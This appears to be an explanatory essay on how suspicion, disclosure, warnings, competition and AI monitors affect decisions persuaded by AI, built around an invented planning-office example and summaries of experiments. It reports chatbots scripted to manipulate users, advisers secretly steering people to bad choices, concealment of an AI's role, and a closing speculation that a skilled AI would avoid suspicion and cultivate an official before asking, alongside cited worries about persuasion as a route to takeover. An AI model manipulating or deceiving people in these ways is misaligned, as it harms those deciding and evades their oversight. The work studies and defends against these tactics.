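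The researchers attribute this to how rarely people start a conversation in which such an argument would fit. That rarity would protect a planning office much less, because every conversation about an application concerns the building, and a hidden AI's argument would fit in any of them.

### When a trusted person makes the case

Recipients may also not know that an AI drafted a message a person sends them, because the EU's disclosure duty doesn't cover this. Phoning to confirm the sender's identity doesn't help, because the sender is real, unlike the colleagues on the video call in the Arup fraud. The recipient could find a problem only by checking the proposal itself.

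A person can pass on an AI's persuasion without being dishonest. A developer's AI might convince a respected local architect, who then recommends the building to the planning officer in good faith. The officer has no reason to suspect the architect of manipulating her.

The AI would probably lose some of its persuasive advantage when a person relays its arguments. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it did no better than coached debaters once it had to write at human length and speed, and an architect speaking in a meeting has the same limits. A written report doesn't have those limits, because the AI can make it any length and include any number of facts. The AI addressed people directly in the persuasion experiments, so they can't show how much of the effect of its arguments remains when someone else passes them on.

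In the invented planning example, hiding the AI's role could save 15 days. The decision takes 55 days if a human agent presents a case that the AI wrote, because the AI's arguments shorten the deliberation but not the hearing. It takes 70 days if the AI presents its own case and arouses suspicion. If the office discovers the hidden AI and orders the 20-day review, the total is 75 days, so hiding the AI is quicker on average unless the chance of discovery is above 75%.

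But people lost more of others' trust when someone else revealed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. If discovery sent the application back to the start and added 60 days, hiding the AI would be slower on average once the chance of discovery passed 25%. Both figures assume that disclosing the AI always triggers the review. If it did so less than a quarter of the time, disclosure would be faster than hiding the AI even with no risk of discovery, because disclosure also saves the 5 days of hearing.

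### Getting used to AI

People who use AI every day may stop being wary of it. Consumers' aversion to AI has weakened over the past decade, and trust in AI seems to go with compliance. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 Americans planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them and praising the worse of two hotels. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of the chatbot's suggestions (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less manipulation (−0.33). But the researchers measured trust after the conversations, so a pleasant conversation could have produced both the trust and the compliance.

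Familiarity doesn't guarantee influence, since participants in the basic income experiment had used their chatbot for a month before it began trying to persuade them. People also learn from experience when an AI is wrong. The main evidence is the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers paid 888 people for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. Some answered alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The persuader was either a human who earned money for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Participants knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

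Participants gave the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, to about 4 points by the tenth. The humans were as persuasive at the end as at the beginning. In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, started about 7 points above the humans of the first experiment and lost 0.8 points per question, so it ended about level with them.

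Liu and colleagues didn't measure suspicion, so they haven't shown that it caused the decline. Analyses they hadn't planned in advance suggest that people learned the AI was unreliable. Compliance fell by 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for the wrong answer, but by less than a third as much when it argued for the right one, and that smaller decline could be due to chance.

Some participants stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After this happened, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (59.1%, against 60.0%). If these participants were just stubborn, they should have resisted human persuaders more as well.

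People therefore seem to have held mistakes against the AI more than against humans. One possible reason is that Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than humans did. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which confident speakers lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. Participants may also have come to recognise Claude's way of arguing, which had 5.3 repetitive features per conversation in an automated count, compared with 3.1 for humans.

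The quiz measured compliance, not decision time. It suggests that a planning office will increasingly resist an AI that misleads it every week, but that an AI that is nearly always right could keep its influence and get faster approvals. The AI's mistakes were also unusually easy to spot in the quiz, because participants often knew the answer themselves. People who answered alone got 70% of the questions right. A planning officer, by contrast, may not learn for years that approving a building was a mistake.

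People can also trust AI in general and still doubt a particular conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with an AI that argued about housing policy or another political question. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance.

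"Half" may overstate the warning's effect. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced opinion change by 2.1 points, compared with an average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The warning worked without details about the conversation, and adding which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

This complicates the finding that an ordinary AI label does nothing. People may not need to know whom an AI works for, as long as something reminds them that it could work for somebody. But this may depend on the topic, since Costello and colleagues detected no such loss when they gave people a notice before conversations about conspiracy theories.

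Each participant in these experiments had one conversation, so the results don't show whether the tenth warning would work as well as the first. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review computer security research that found people get used to repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings change their appearance. People in an office could therefore stop paying attention to the warning while the AI was still new to them.

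### Deadlines and rivals

Even a suspicious counterpart may decide quickly if, like the players in the bargaining games, it would lose too much by waiting.

A deadline limits how much suspicion can slow a decision. Suppose the law gives the planning office 60 days to decide on an application that would take 50 days without suspicion and 70 with it. The officer then has to decide with half of the extra 20 days of review unfinished. This helps the developer if the law treats silence as approval, but if silence counts as refusal, the developer would do better to give her more time.

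Competition can push people to decide quickly even when nobody has set a deadline. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI could persuade even people who distrust it, by finding deals that really are good for them. The main example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. Senators got committees they valued more, and Johnson got influence. Many of them dealt with him even though they disliked and distrusted him.

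Binder points out that someone who refuses such a deal takes the whole loss from refusing and does almost nothing to stop others from accepting. His argument is about power rather than speed, and it rests on a political example rather than data about AI. But it suggests a reason to hurry, since a town that spends three extra weeks checking a developer's AI may lose the building to the next town.

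How much a rival should hurry the officer depends on what she already thinks of the proposal. In the earlier invented example, a good building is worth 10 to the town, a bad one costs it 20, and a check costs 4.5. Suppose she thinks the proposal has a 70% chance of being good. Approving at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and checking first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 4.5 = 2.5, so she should check. If there is a chance *r* that the developer leaves while she is checking, the check is worth only

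7 × (1 − *r*) − 4.5

which is less than 1 once *r* is above about 21%. She should then approve without checking.

After a compelling case from the superb AI, she puts the chance at only 51%, so approving at once would be a mistake however many other towns are interested. Once the risk of losing the developer passes about 12%, checking isn't worthwhile either, and she should refuse immediately. A rival speeds up her decision in both cases, but leads her to approve only if the proposal already looked fairly good.

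### Checking with another AI

Scrutiny might also become fast. A persuasive AI can make far more claims than an official could look up during a meeting, but another AI could check many of them while the first is still talking. Checking would then add little or no time to the decision.

Experiments have begun to test this kind of help. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had an AI advise 120 people on four tasks: hiring someone, giving a coding assistant access to files, choosing a business strategy and investing money. In half of the tasks, the adviser secretly tried to steer them towards a bad choice. For some participants, a second AI, the "warden", followed the conversation and sent them private warnings of suspected manipulation, but it couldn't block anything.

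The manipulative adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser, so people may not need an assistant as capable as the persuader. In simulations where AI models played the people being advised, the adviser succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. But the researchers found that any single model predicted people's decisions poorly.

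Wardens also cast doubt on honest advice. People followed good advice 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden. In the hiring task, the warden too often mistook a normal discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. In the file task, people with a warden usually responded to an honest request by offering something narrower, such as a single file instead of a whole folder, rather than refusing outright.

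Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether it helps to make people stop and think. Their assistant, an animated dog, barked when it detected manipulation. Participants without any help followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, while those who saw warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. Those who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing followed 63.0%, which the researchers could not clearly distinguish from either of the other groups. Of the participants who could dismiss the warnings, 13% chose the hotel that was worse and more expensive, compared with 50% of those without help.

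With only 30 people per group, the experiment can't show that forcing people to pause makes a warning less effective. But it doesn't support the idea that a warning works only if it slows people down. Participants also resisted manipulation without being able to point to it, since 80% of them never flagged a manipulative message. The warning also gave about four false alarms in 28 messages, so regular users might learn to ignore it.

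Neither experiment can show how much time an AI assistant saves, because the researchers largely fixed the length of the conversations. The planning example shows how accurate a quick check would have to be. Suppose the superb AI has made a compelling case and the officer's own AI can check it in an hour, which reduces the decision's value by 0.5. If the officer's AI passes every good proposal and one in five bad ones, the decision is both faster and better than with the slow but perfect check, which reduces the value by 4.5. After these deductions, the quick check is worth about 2.6 on average and the slow one 0.6.

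A less accurate assistant would not be enough. The warden let through nearly half of the manipulation that would otherwise have succeeded. If the officer's AI passed the same share of bad proposals, the quick check would be almost useless, and she should go back to the slow one. Some checks also can't be done in a conversation. An AI can find last year's traffic count in seconds, but if there isn't one, somebody has to count the cars.

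People may use AI help whether or not an institution plans for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their 1,500 British participants' writing through an AI detector, which flagged 92 of them as having written at least some of it with AI. Such detectors make mistakes, and leaving these participants out didn't change the results. If an official lets her own AI answer the developer's AI, hearing the case could take seconds, and the time to reach a decision would depend almost entirely on which checks she still requires.

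### Whether persuasive AI will get a hearing

Writers who have examined AI persuasion outside experiments disagree about how much it matters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a blog post from November, finds little sign of it in politics or on social media. In the American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet Democrats did about four points better than polls had predicted in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and only 10–20% of those who replied, or at most about three in every thousand voters texted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

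Election results are weak evidence because they have many causes and an advert isn't a conversation. The low response to the texts is more informative. Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments have agreed to pay attention, which makes them much easier to persuade than strangers.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, agrees that attention is the main obstacle. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48–75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI is therefore only somewhat cheaper, even though it can talk to millions of people at once.

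Tadepalli and Simon don't predict decision times, but their argument implies that most people will ignore an AI's request or quickly turn it down, without needing to be suspicious. That would do little to protect a planning office, which has to consider what a developer's AI says even if voters would ignore it.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) considers superhuman persuasion one of the most important dangers of AI and a key ability in many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover. Linch accepts that today's systems are less persuasive outside the laboratory, where they rank somewhere between ordinary people and professionals, but worries about future systems. In a later note, Linch considers it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can fully automate AI research, and leans towards making a pause in AI development a higher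 priority.

Linch's definition of "superhuman" matters to whether suspicion would slow a decision. Linch uses the word for an AI that is clearly better than the best humans in several important ways, such as one substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Such an AI doesn't need irresistible arguments or tricks that hijack the mind. The definition also covers building relationships and changing what people expect others to do, for example by convincing each general that all the others support a coup.

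Linch doesn't discuss decision times, so what follows is an inference. An AI with a great diplomat's skill would try not to arouse suspicion. It could give an officer time when pressure would annoy her, or tell her that the next town is about to sign. It could also win her over long before it needed anything. Decision latency starts only when the request arrives, so a one-day approval might follow a year of helpful answers about drains and traffic.
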